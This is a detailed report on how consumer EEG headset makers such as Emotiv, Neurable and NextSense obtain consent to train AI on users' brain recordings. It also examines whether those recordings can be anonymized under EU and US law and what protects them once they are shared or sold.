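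Neurable's 2024 policy shows that a company can write a purpose clause specifically for brain data. The policy allows Neurable to tailor marketing messages to a customer's interests, "but not based on your Focus data or your Brainwave data". It makes no such exception for improving the services or developing new products, so Neurable can presumably use brainwave data for both. Neurable could have stated just as briefly whether those purposes included training AI.

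Neurable also spreads its disclosures across several documents. Its separate policy on consumer health data lists brainwave data but refers readers to the app policy for a fuller description of each purpose. In a blog post, Neurable says that when it builds new biomarkers or refines its algorithms, "data informs improvement". The clearest sentence about training is in the website policy, which a customer setting up the headphones has little reason to open.

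## What counts as consent to AI training

A company can disclose AI training in its policy without ever asking customers to agree to it. In their policies and terms, companies treat four different kinds of behaviour as consent:

- Accepting terms at sign-up: the customer presses a button once, and the company takes this as agreement to every document behind it.
- Continuing to use the product: the company posts new terms, and the customer puts the headband on again.
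- Not opting out: the company uses the recordings for a purpose unless the customer objects.
- Opting in separately: the company does not use the recordings for a purpose, such as research or training, until the customer agrees to that purpose.

Suppose two people buy the same headband for its sleep reports, and only one of them minds if the company trains AI on the recordings. Both sign up and keep wearing the headband, so the company can't tell from either action which of them objects. An opt-out helps only if the person who objects knows about the training and finds the setting. With a separate opt-in, that person can keep their recordings out of training by doing nothing.

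### What customers have to click

In its policy of July 3, 2025, Emotiv relied mostly on sign-up for consent: "We seek and record your consent to these terms when you sign up." Those terms included a statement that the customer had read and agreed to the privacy policy. Customers who accepted Emotiv's software licence also made their EEG data available for research and for improving its services. Some Emotiv apps let customers opt out of this, but the company warned that it would restrict its services if they did.

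Emotiv required much more specific consent in two situations. Third-party apps had to get a customer's explicit consent before receiving their EEG data. Volunteers in online experiments had to agree each time they took part, and Emotiv promised to tell them the purpose of each experiment. Emotiv's own online games required no separate consent, because accepting the software licence covered whatever customers' headsets recorded during play.

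Customers accept Neurable's current terms, which took effect on November 30, 2026, by selecting "I agree" when they create an account. Neurable states that this click is not consent to collecting or sharing neural data: "We ask for that consent separately in the App". In its August 2024 policy, Neurable made a narrower promise, to collect raw EEG only from customers who opt in.

Neither promise mentions a separate choice about training. Under the 2026 terms, customers also give Neurable a licence to use de-identified recordings "to improve the Service, including its models and features". The licence is subject to any consent the customer has given, but the terms describe this as consent to collection and sharing. Unless the app asks for separate consent to training, a customer who allows collection to see a focus score may be allowing training as well. Neurable's *Consumer Health Data Privacy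 Policy* (2024) adds to the doubt because it excludes de-identified data from the health data for which the company seeks consent.

NextSense's promise of explicit consent is hard to reconcile with its full privacy policy. At the top of the page that Shure wrote for the company, NextSense promises never to use customers' data without their explicit consent and says data sharing is "off by default". The full policy underneath begins, "By using our Services, you agree to the terms of this Privacy Policy." Putting in the earbuds counts as using the service, but it isn't explicit consent. NextSense may well show a consent screen in its app, but the policy doesn't describe one.

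Bradbury and Tech Times UK both report that Interaxon, which makes Muse, added a sentence about AI training to its privacy policy. Neither quotes a consent clause or mentions a new button or setting, so it is unclear from these accounts whether Interaxon gave users a choice. Bradbury advises readers to ask about opting out.

| Company and document | How customers accept the terms | What needs a separate opt-in |
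|---|---|---|
| Emotiv, July 2025 policy | Agree at sign-up; accept the software licence | Sharing with other companies' apps; experiments |
| Neurable, November 2026 terms | Select "I agree" when creating an account | Collecting or sharing neural data |
| NextSense, September 2025 policy | Use the product | Sharing identifiable data for purposes such as a research study |
| Interaxon, revised 2026 policy | Not reported | Not reported |

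Emotiv, Neurable and NextSense all ask for separate consent before some kinds of sharing with third parties. Neurosity's 2019 policy did the same. It let customers choose whether to join a research programme involving third parties, but counted the company's own research among the ordinary uses of their data. This arrangement suits customers who mainly worry about who sees their recordings, but it does little for those who object to AI training, because a company can train a model without sharing the recordings.

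Treating continued use as consent matters most when a company later adds a new purpose for the data. Under Neurable's August 2024 policy, people who keep using the product after a policy change acknowledge that the new version applies. A company that added AI training to its policy could use such a clause to claim that everyone still using its headset had accepted the change.

Neurable's 2026 terms are stricter. A material change applies to customers only after they accept it in the app, and no change to the terms can expand the use of neural data without separate consent. This promise covers changes to the terms of service, but Neurable describes most of its data practices in its privacy policies.

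### The Emotiv case

Emotiv lost a court case over consent two years before it issued its July 2025 policy. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*, by two Lund University researchers, describes the case of Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator who used Emotiv's Insight headset and discovered that by accepting the terms he had given the company a worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual licence over his brain data. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he couldn't access or export them unless he paid for a premium account.

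In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional right to mental integrity. In 2021, Chile had become the first country to amend its constitution to protect "neurorights", according to Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025). The court found that Emotiv needed express consent to use the data for scientific research and had not obtained it. The judges wrote that information collected for other purposes "cannot be used differently without its owner's knowledge and approval". They ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data immediately and banned sales of the Insight in Chile until the company revised its privacy policies.

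Girardi had accepted the terms, but the court evidently did not regard this as express consent to research. The same reasoning could apply to a company that collects recordings for sleep reports and then trains a general AI model on them. But the ruling concerned scientific research, and the judges relied on a constitutional protection that most countries lack. Open Forum notes that the headsets remained on sale elsewhere.

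Emotiv's July 2025 policy was more specific than the licence Girardi had accepted, at least as Open Forum describes it. Emotiv named research as a purpose and let customers opt out in some apps, but they still gave permission for research by accepting a licence agreement, much as Girardi had.

Emotiv explains on its help page *How is my data stored and used?* that anonymized recordings in its cloud help its neuroscientists conduct research and "develop new algorithms". Anyone who found the page could therefore learn that Emotiv used recordings to develop software. Emotiv also calls informed consent a cornerstone of an ethical framework for new technology, and promises not to sell customers' data without explicit permission. It says customers can "participate anonymously in scientific and commercial research", which sounds like volunteering, but under the July 2025 policy, accepting the software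 licence was enough to include them.

許 reports that the 2026 investigation found Emotiv had trained a "Large Brain Model" on recordings from users of its high-end devices. Emotiv then revised its policy to say it would train models on de-identified neural data only if users opted in. This goes much further than adding a sentence about training, because customers who never see the new policy are excluded by default. But 許 does not quote the new clause or include a statement from Emotiv, so it is unclear whether the opt-in applies to recordings the company already had, or whether customers who decline lose any features.

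Emotiv's *Cookie Policy* (2026), effective August 6, describes a cookie banner that shows what a good opt-in could look like. Website visitors can accept or reject cookies in the same number of clicks, and the two choices are equally prominent. Emotiv asks again at least once every 12 months, and visitors who decline functional and analytics cookies keep their core access. The policy does not apply to EEG data, which Emotiv covers in its privacy policy and a separate health data policy. If the new training opt-in worked like the cookie banner, it would answer most of the objections to the July 2025 arrangement.

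An opt-in also has to be offered to the person whose brain activity the device records, who may not be the account holder. In July 2025, Emotiv required customers who supplied information about someone else, such as a study partner, to promise that they had that person's informed written consent. If a laboratory had recorded 20 volunteers with an Emotiv headset, one researcher would have clicked to agree for all of them, and the volunteers would have learned about Emotiv's AI training only if the laboratory had told them.

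### Whether accepting a policy means agreeing to training

A company could argue that customers who accepted its policy agreed to AI training. For this to show that they knowingly and freely agreed, four things have to be true:

1. The customer saw the policy before accepting it.
2. The customer could understand it.
3. The policy named AI training as a use of the recordings.
4. The customer could have refused the training and kept the product.

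Most people do not read the policies they accept. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Seventy-four percent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up option. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that would take about half an hour to read. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to hand over a first-born child as payment.

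Surveys of the general public suggest that agreeing to policies without reading them is widespread, although someone buying a device that records their brain might be more careful than a student joining a social network. *How Americans View Data Privacy* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reports that 56% of the 5,101 US adults surveyed said they frequently click "agree" without reading what they are agreeing to. Emotiv's *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation* acknowledges that everyday users may not have time to go through detailed policies and terms. Yet under Emotiv's July 2025 terms, everyone who signed up confirmed that they had read the privacy policy.

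The less a customer would expect a use of their data, the weaker an unread privacy policy is as evidence that they agreed to it. Unread terms can still count, since a company can fairly object that hardly any online agreement would be valid otherwise. People accept terms without reading them because they assume the contents are ordinary, which is usually a sensible way to save time. But that assumption only covers uses they would expect. Anyone who buys a sleep headband expects the company to analyse their recordings for a sleep report. Experts cited by 許 argue that agreeing to this is not the same as agreeing to AI training.

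Even customers who read a policy may not learn what they need to know. In the Pew survey, 61% of adults thought privacy policies were ineffective at explaining how companies use people's data. Emotiv told customers in its July 2025 policy that EEG data on its own "does not and cannot identify you". Researchers dispute this, so customers who agreed to share recordings because of that assurance may have misjudged the risk.

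In *Neurable's Neuroethics Compass* (2025), an article setting out the company's principles, Molnar proposes a demanding standard for consent: people should understand what they are opting into, why, and what they get in return, including the implications of saying no. Molnar also writes that Neurable trains its models on "consented, de-identified neurodata". Neurable's 2026 terms meet this standard only in part, because the company tells customers that de-identified data may improve its models but not what those models might later infer from a recording.

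There is less evidence about what people think of brain data collection in particular. *Privacy in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Kablo and Arias-Cabarcos, 2023) surveyed 287 people. Respondents were interested in the technology, but privacy was critical to whether they found it acceptable, and the results highlighted the importance of consent. This supports asking people about training, but it does not show that most Muse or Emotiv customers would have refused.

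Only some companies' policies name AI training. Interaxon's old policy did not explicitly mention it, so even Muse users who read the whole policy could not have specifically agreed to it. Emotiv's July 2025 policy mentioned "scientific and historical research", which few customers would take to include training a commercial AI model. Over half of the companies that Genser and colleagues reviewed did not mention neural data, let alone training on it. Neurable's 2026 terms are much more explicit about training, at least for models that improve its own service.

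Whether a customer can refuse and still use a feature depends on what they refuse. If a company's server computes the sleep report, a customer who won't upload the recording can't have the report. But the company doesn't need to train a new model on that recording to produce the report, so a company that withholds features from people who refuse training is usually making a commercial choice. Processing data on the device can also make refusal easier. Molnar writes that Neurable processes signals on the device to reduce the raw data that leaves it. In principle, a customer could get a focus score without giving Neurable the raw EEG.

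Neurable's principles and its terms differ on how to treat customers who refuse new terms. Molnar argues that people should not lose access to a product because they dislike its revised terms. Under the 2026 terms, customers who reject a material change keep the old version, but Neurable may limit features that depend on the change or end their service. Customers who dislike a minor change have to stop using the service.

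Refusing is also harder after someone has paid for a device. A customer may first see the terms while setting up new headphones, and Neurable leaves returns and refunds to the seller. A customer who rejects the terms can't use the app and may not get a refund. It would help to put the training question on the product page and to guarantee that people who decline keep every feature that doesn't depend on training.

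A separate opt-in for AI training names the use, and customers are much more likely to read one sentence on a screen than a long policy. It can also preserve a real choice, if customers can decline and still use the product. But people can click through a consent screen as thoughtlessly as they accept terms, particularly if the agree button is large and bright and the decline button is hard to find.

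### Whether separate consent would harm health research

Companies could reply that asking for separate consent to each use would reduce the data available for health research and make it less representative. Fewer people agree when they have to opt in, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A model trained only on recordings from people who opted in might work poorly for everyone else. Researchers have related concerns about new laws on brain data. The Transmitter's opinion article *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues that laws based on how people use the data can protect basic researchers "without freezing science".

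There is good evidence for part of this reply. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that had asked a total of 161,604 patients for permission to use their records. About two-thirds agreed. Those who agreed differed from those who did not, but the direction and size of the differences varied across studies, which makes the bias hard to predict and correct.

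Asking for separate consent to research could bias the data substantially. Suppose 10% of a company's customers have insomnia, and 60% of them opt in, compared with 30% of other customers. People with insomnia would then make up 18% of the participants, and a researcher who used these recordings to estimate how common insomnia is would get nearly double the true figure for the company's customers. This would add to an existing bias, since the customers don't represent the general population: people who buy sleep headbands are more likely than average to be worried about their sleep.

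Losing the data of customers who don't opt in matters much less to a company with a large archive. Interaxon trained its model on a small fraction of its recordings. If customers who opted in accounted for 1% of the archive, the company would still have about 167,000 hours, more than three times what it used. At the same opt-in rate, a small company with a few hundred customers might have too little data to train a model.

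The reply is also stronger for health research than for product development. A study of whether sleep EEG can predict dementia might help people who never buy a headband, and some would accept looser consent rules for that reason, whereas a better focus score mainly benefits the company and its customers. Emotiv's help page groups scientific and commercial research together, but an argument for making scientific research easier does not automatically apply to commercial research.

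Some companies already ask for separate consent to research. Molnar writes that research data at Neurable is opt-in. In its July 2025 policy, Emotiv required volunteers to agree each time they took part in an experiment, and noted that the organisers might pay them. This was Emotiv's strictest consent rule, and it covered the activity most like a conventional research study. Users only had to accept a software licence for Emotiv to use their everyday recordings to improve its own products.

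## Whether brain recordings can be made anonymous

In July 2025, Emotiv excluded EEG data from personal information, saying that on its own it "does not and cannot identify you". *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) points out that most privacy regulations do not treat de-identified or aggregate data as personal data, so companies often need no consent to use it.

Companies use several similar words for what they do to recordings:

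- Removing direct identifiers: the company deletes the name and email address and leaves the recording as it was.
- Replacing identifiers with a code, or pseudonymization: the company files the recording under a number and keeps a record of whose number it is.
- Aggregating: the company combines many people's data, either into statistics or into a pool of individual recordings.
- Anonymizing: the company changes the data until nobody can reasonably link it to a person.

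A company can easily delete names from its brain recordings and confirm that they are gone, but it is much harder to know whether the remaining data is anonymous, because that depends on what information other people have and what they can do with it.

### What the policies promise

Interaxon removed names and email addresses before it trained its model. According to Emotiv's July 2025 policy, when a customer opened an account, the company created an OwnerID, which it called an "anonymous, unique identification number", and attached the EEG recordings to it. The customer's name and email address were attached to a separate EmotivID. The user account linked the two IDs so that customers could log in and see their own recordings.

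A number that can be traced to a named account is a pseudonym, and Emotiv itself called this arrangement "pseudonymization". It also wrote that a limited number of its staff could access both the personal information and the EEG data. The claim that EEG data cannot identify anyone depends on the words "on its own", because Emotiv also held the linked personal information while a customer's account was open.

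Other parts of the policy are hard to reconcile with the claim. Emotiv told customers that it collected protected health information when they submitted EEG data, which it defined as "individually identifiable health information". It also classified age, gender, country of residence and birth, handedness, education, number of languages spoken and musical ability as non-identifying, although a few of these together can identify one person.

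Emotiv has since revised its policy on AI training, and the published accounts of the revision don't mention this sentence. The wording around it seems to have changed. Emotiv's August 2026 cookie policy refers to "Neural Data" and to a separate policy on consumer health data, neither of which appears in the July 2025 text. But in June 2026, the company's help page still described the recordings in its cloud as an "anonymized version of EEG data".

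Neurable's August 2024 policy doesn't distinguish between de-identified and anonymized data. It says Neurable makes data "de-identified and/or anonymized" by removing whatever makes it identifiable to the customer, and that Neurable won't re-identify it. The policy doesn't explain what Neurable removes from the brain recording itself, as opposed to the account details around it. It also mentions no similar promise from third parties that receive the data.

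Neurosity was more cautious in 2019, defining personal information to include any data that "could reasonably be linked back to you". Under that definition, whether a recording counts as personal information depends on evidence about whether it can be matched to a person, and Neurosity would have to reconsider as matching techniques improved. Emotiv instead decided in its definitions whether recordings count.

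### How software recognizes a person from EEG

Software can test whether an unnamed recording comes from the same person as a named one. It filters both recordings, cuts them into short stretches, and computes features from each stretch, such as the strength of each rhythm at each electrode. It stores the named recording's features as a reference, measures how far the unnamed recording's features are from that reference, and reports a match if the distance is small enough. With several named people on file, it can instead pick the person whose reference is closest.

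One common set of features describes how the voltages at different electrodes rise and fall together:

$$C=\frac{1}{t}XX^{\top}$$

Here $X$ is a table with one row per electrode and one column per reading, and $t$ is the number of readings. The result is a covariance matrix, which contains $c(c+1)/2$ different numbers for $c$ electrodes. A cap with 22 electrodes gives 253 numbers and a headband with four gives only 10, although software can get more by repeating the calculation for each rhythm.

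A stricter threshold for a match lets fewer strangers through but rejects the right person more often. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

### What the experiments found

Tech Times UK reports that in a 2018 study at Korea University, software identified people from EEG recorded at rest with a mean accuracy of 88.4%. The study had 17 participants, so random guessing would have been right 5.9% of the time.

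Later experiments used larger groups or longer gaps between recordings. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025), a paper on anonymizing EEG, cites a model that recognized people with over 95% accuracy in a group of 109. It also cites a test with 12 users in which ten seconds of signal was enough for recognition, even between recordings made almost a year apart.

The gap between recordings matters because, if the reference and the unnamed recording come from the same sitting, software may partly be recognizing how the cap sat that day. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, avoided this by using two public datasets in which each volunteer imagined movements in two separate sessions. The software learned from one session, with each person's recordings labelled, and then had to identify who produced each short trial in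 the other. The best of five methods was right 90.8% of the time in both datasets. When all of a person's trials were pooled into one decision, it identified everyone in the smaller dataset and 90.7% of people in the larger one.

| Experiment | People | Electrodes | Gap between recordings | Accuracy | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea University, 2018 | 17 | Not reported | Not reported | 88.4% | 5.9% |
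| Model cited in *Bridging Privacy and Utility* | 109 | Not reported | Not reported | Over 95% | 0.9% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan, smaller dataset | 9 | 22 | Separate sessions | 90.8% | 11.1% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan, larger dataset | 54 | 20 | Separate sessions | 90.8% | 1.9% |

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) reported weaker results using a simple matching method on six public datasets. The equal error rate was about 7% to 8% for imagined movement. For people at rest it was between 34% and 49%, and at the study's standard threshold the software accepted more than 80% of strangers. This is consistent with the Korean result, because picking the closest of 17 people is easier than deciding whether a recording belongs to a particular person. Someone trying to identify a stray recording usually faces the harder task, since its owner may not be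 among the people on file.

The review *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) concludes that identifying information in EEG persists across tasks and mental states, and doubts that conventional de-identification meaningfully protects neural records. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. Experts rated 34 types of brain data from 1 to 5 on how likely the data was to reveal who someone is, and on how well it distinguished one person from another. Raw EEG scored 2 on the first measure and 3 on the second. The experts classed it as "distinctive", meaning that it poses no obvious risk of re-identification but has features that can set a person apart.

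Their main reason is that an attacker needs a reference recording labelled with the person's name, and few databases of named brain recordings are available. They also complain that researchers write "re-identification" after showing only that recordings are distinctive, which leads lawyers to treat the data as identifiable. That is a fair criticism of the experiments above, which all gave the software labelled references.

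The ratings have weaknesses too. The experts gave the power spectrum, a summary of how strong each rhythm is, a higher score than raw EEG on both questions (2.5 and 4). But anyone with a raw recording can compute its power spectrum, so the raw recording can't be safer. Many of the experts also work with shared brain data and have an interest in keeping it easy to share. And a consumer EEG company, unlike a stranger who downloads a research dataset, already has a large collection of recordings linked to named accounts.

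None of these experiments tested overnight recordings from a four-electrode headband. The volunteers were awake, and those in Muhaimin and Nagarajan's experiment wore about five times as many electrodes. A headband can slip during the night or sit differently the next evening, which should make matching harder. But a customer may record eight hours a night for years, while the experiments often used only seconds of recording. Tech Times UK rightly notes that research on clinical EEG does not establish the same risks for Muse recordings. It also doesn't establish that they are safe, and Emotiv would need evidence of safety to justify the word "cannot".

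### From 17 people to 200,000

High accuracy in a small group can mean little in a large one. Let $f$ be the chance that a stranger's recording falsely matches, and $N$ the number of strangers. If the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{no false match})=(1-f)^N.$$

If the software has a 1% chance of a false match for each stranger, it has a $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, chance of making none among 16 strangers, the number of other people in the Korean study. Among 1,000 strangers, that chance falls to about 0.004%, and the software would produce ten false matches on average. Among 200,000 people, roughly the number of users Muse reported in 2024, it would average 2,000. The right customer might well be among the matches, but the software couldn't identify which one.

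Muhaimin and Nagarajan's results show this effect on a small scale. One of their methods identified 87% of trials correctly among nine people from the larger dataset, but 66% among all 54. Pernet and colleagues cite a similar fall for MRI scans with the face removed. Matching these scans to photographs succeeded 9.6% of the time with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000.

However, an attacker rarely has to search everyone. Suppose a company has 200,000 customers and shares recordings with the kind of demographic details that Emotiv called non-identifying. If 5% of the customers live in Canada and half of those are women, 5,000 remain. If 2% of them are 43 years old, that leaves 100, of whom perhaps ten are left-handed. If only one of the ten speaks four languages, the attacker has found her without looking at any EEG. These proportions are invented, and real characteristics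 are not independent, but a few such details narrow the search quickly.

The recording can then identify the person among those who match the other details. With 16 strangers left, the odds are the same as in the small experiment. The date and time of each recording could also help, since people post about bad nights and many wear a second sleep tracker. Even a poor match narrows the search. In the MRI example, 0.03% is about 260 times better than guessing among 865,000 people.

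A large customer base therefore protects people mainly against an attacker who has only a recording. If a company removes names but keeps ages, locations and times, its customers lose much of that protection.

### Inference without a match

Anyone who already knows whose recording it is, such as the company that holds the customer's account, doesn't need to match it to other data to identify the customer. Neurable tells customers that it may "create, infer, or generate" consumer health data from the data it collects.

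Magee and colleagues report that researchers have predicted drug use, mental health conditions, personality traits and sexual orientation from EEG, eye-tracking and heart-rate data. These studies don't show that a company could make the same predictions from a sleep headband's recordings. But Muse hopes to find signs of cognitive decline in its customers' recordings, so it can hardly argue that removing names leaves nothing sensitive in them.

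Knowing that a person took part in a study can be enough to reveal private information about them. If a company publishes recordings from a group of customers who all have insomnia, and a colleague mentions having been in the study, everyone who hears it learns that the colleague has insomnia. Pernet and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and note that it works because everyone in the dataset shares the characteristic. Better anonymization of the EEG signal would not prevent it.

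A model can also affect people who never contributed a recording. One trained on anonymous recordings from thousands of customers might detect early dementia in a new customer who wanted only a sleep score. Anonymizing the training data protects only the people in it, so the new customer needs other protections, such as limits on what the company may infer.

### Legal tests of anonymity in the EU

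The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. The most detailed guidance on how to tell the two apart is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB adopted this version for public consultation in July 2026.

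The EDPB interprets identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. The legal test includes any means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, technology and other information available. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

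The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without having told people it would do so. The SRB could trace the codes back to people but argued that Deloitte could not.

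The Court accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. This helps a company that sends coded brain recordings to a laboratory that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. But the Court held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify them at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to name the recipient.

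Under that reasoning, Emotiv's coded recordings were personal data in Emotiv's hands for as long as it could connect an OwnerID to an account, whether or not the brainwaves themselves could be matched to a person. The brainwave-matching experiments matter only after a company destroys that link or when it gives the recordings to someone who never had it.

For those cases, the EDPB proposes three checks:

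1. No record isolation: no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
2. No linkage: nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
3. No inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that passes all three checks is anonymous, but if it fails one, the company has to investigate further to determine whether it is still anonymous. A raw overnight recording fails the isolation check almost automatically, because no two people produce the same 29 million readings. Whether the recording is anonymous then depends on who might receive it and what other information they have. A research laboratory with strict access controls might be unable to identify anyone, while another headband company with some of the same customers might succeed.

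Several of the EDPB's points would make it harder for companies to claim broadly that their data is anonymous. A contract that forbids re-identification is not equivalent to a legal prohibition, and companies should use one only alongside technical measures. They should be wary of arguing that nobody would want to identify the people in the data. A dataset counts as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so one customer with a very unusual recording can prevent the whole dataset from qualifying. Companies should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it.

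Under the EDPB's draft, removing names and email addresses would not be enough to justify the word "de-identified" in Interaxon's new sentence about training. Interaxon may have done more than the published accounts describe, such as removing serial numbers or exact times, but customers can't tell whether it has.

### Legal tests in US states

US state laws often define "de-identified" more strictly than companies do. Under California's consumer privacy law, information is de-identified only if a business cannot reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract. Colorado's test is similar.

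Neurable's promise not to re-identify data resembles the public commitment in these laws, although the company said in 2024 that it was still too small for the state laws to apply. A company that removes names and makes this promise still does not meet California's definition if it keeps recordings that it can reasonably link to a customer. The definition's reference to inference could matter just as much for brain data, since companies keep recordings because they can draw conclusions from them.

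Some privacy laws may not cover brain data in the first place. *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update* (Mathews, 2025) lists four states with laws on neural data: Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana. Colorado's definition refers to data used or intended for identification, so it is unclear whether recordings used only for a sleep report count. Illinois's biometric privacy law lists only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the hand or face as identifiers, and Magee and colleagues doubt that it covers EEG.

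Definitions that depend on identification suit fingerprints, because a fingerprint reveals little except whose it is. A brain recording may reveal something about a person's health even if no one uses it to identify them. Magee and colleagues therefore want stronger protection for such data even after a company has de-identified or aggregated it.

### Technical protections and their costs

One approach is to alter the signal so that it no longer identifies the person it came from. Muhaimin and Nagarajan designed a transformation that makes each person's covariance features resemble the group's average. In their tests, the best attack's accuracy at identifying people fell from 90.8% to 15.6% among nine people, which is close to chance, and to 9.9% among 54 people, which is still about five times chance. The transformation also made the software that decoded imagined movements less accurate,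 by 7.0 percentage points in the smaller dataset and 2.1 in the larger one. Another decoder lost 6.9 points in the larger dataset and ended at 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

A headband company couldn't adopt this method as it stands, because the method keeps only rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second and so discards the slow waves that mark deep sleep. It was effective against the five attacks the researchers tried, but a different attack might still work.

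Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method. The company adds random noise, in an amount chosen so that one person's data can have only a limited effect on what it releases:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one person's data, $M$ is the procedure that adds the noise, and $S$ is any set of possible results. A small $\varepsilon$ means the results look nearly the same whichever dataset the company used. With $\varepsilon=1$, a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with one dataset as with the other, apart from a small allowance, $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=10$, it can be about 22,000 times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee.

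In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq and Toorani (2026) of the University of South-Eastern Norway tried to anonymize clinical recordings from 17 patients. They reduced each patient's EEG to 363 features and added noise. Even with $\varepsilon=10$, the noise was about 19 times as large as the signal. Before they added the noise, a classifier correctly sorted 12 of the 17 patients into those with and without epilepsy. Afterwards it labelled all 17 as having epilepsy, which was correct for five.

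The original classifier was not impressive either, since calling every patient healthy would also have been right 12 times. Seventeen patients are too few to show how much accuracy a company with 200,000 customers would lose by using differential privacy. The researchers also released a noisy record for each patient, which is a demanding use of the method. A company training a model can instead add noise to the model's updates. Each update can draw on many customers, so the same amount of noise distorts it less. To protect a customer rather than a single night's recording, the company would have to limit the combined effect of all that customer's nights.

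Tech Times UK quotes Sadiq and Toorani's warning that conventional anonymization is often insufficient for signals like these. The warning is reasonable, but it comes from their background discussion. Their experiment provides evidence about the drawbacks of protecting the data, but it does not measure the risk of re-identification because they did not try to re-identify anyone.

A company could also train on synthetic recordings, which a model generates to resemble real ones. A synthetic recording doesn't belong to any particular customer. But Pernet and colleagues warn that generative models trained on brain scans can memorise those scans. The company would have to check the synthetic recordings for near-copies of real ones, and it would still need real recordings to train the generative model.

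On-device processing avoids much of the problem by keeping the recording on the phone or headset. Magee and colleagues found one company, the headset maker Magic Leap, that guaranteed that it processed biometric data on the Magic Leap 2 by default and never collected the data. If a headband company did the same, it would lose its training data, and its software would have to run on a phone's battery and processor. Customers would lose cloud backup and the chance to have old sleep recordings reanalysed with better software.

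Federated learning is a compromise in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends the company only the changes to the model, which the company combines. Sadiq and Toorani describe a version of this for hospitals and note that these updates can leak information about the recordings behind them. Secure aggregation reduces the leak by revealing only the combined update to the server. A headband company that used both could train a model without collecting users' overnight EEG recordings, but it would have to coordinate training across thousands of phones and couldn't inspect the recordings when something went wrong.

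## Sharing, selling and transferring brain data

Whether someone can trace a nameless recording to a customer depends partly on who receives it. Brain data can benefit or reach people outside the company that recorded it in five ways:

- Using a service provider: another business, such as a cloud host, stores or processes the recordings on the company's behalf.
- Sharing with a partner: a university, app developer or other business receives recordings for its own work.
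- Selling: the recipient gives the company money, or something else of value, for the recordings.
- Licensing a model: the company keeps the recordings but charges others to use an AI model trained on them.
- Transferring the business: the recordings go to a new owner when someone buys the company or its assets, including in a bankruptcy.

A company that promises not to sell brain data can still share it, transfer it or make money from it. For example, a headband company could keep this promise while storing recordings on a rented server, giving copies to a university sleep laboratory for free, and licensing a model trained on the recordings to a drug company. The company would also keep its promise if an insurer later bought the whole business and got every customer's recordings.

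Some of these arrangements are less worrying than others. Few small companies could run a sleep app without renting servers, and a licensee can use a model without receiving anyone's recordings. But customers are unlikely to learn from a privacy policy that a company has licensed its model. The sharing clauses of Emotiv, Neurable, Neurosity and NextSense cover data but don't mention trained models. Under its 2026 terms, Neurable owns the technology and software underlying its service, presumably including its models.

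### What counts as a sale

California's consumer privacy law defines selling data more broadly than the everyday sense of handing it over for money. As restated in a University of St Andrews privacy policy, the definition includes renting, disclosing, transferring or making available personal information to another business or third party in return for money or other valuable consideration. A headband company that gave a software firm its customers' named recordings in return for a free sleep-staging tool could well be selling data under this law, though most people would call the exchange a partnership.

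The legal definition of "sell" is also narrower than the everyday one in some ways. It covers only personal information, so a company could charge for recordings that met the law's test for de-identified data without "selling" anything under the statute. The statute also exempts mergers, acquisitions and bankruptcies in which a buyer takes control of the business and receives customers' information as one of its assets. A company that writes "we do not sell your data" could therefore be using a definition that excludes transactions its customers may want to prevent.

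Montana's law avoids some of this difficulty by regulating disclosure, so it matters much less whether anyone paid for the data. According to slides from the law firm Cooley, a company's initial request for consent must specify how it may share neural data, and the company needs separate express consent to transfer or disclose it.

### What the sharing clauses allow

NextSense promises more in the introduction to its privacy policy than in the full policy on the same page. In the introduction, Shure writes that the company will never sell or share customers' data without their explicit consent. In the full policy, NextSense promises only that it does not sell "personal data", and it allows itself to share aggregated and anonymized data without an opt-in. Someone who read only the introduction would expect NextSense to ask before sharing that data.

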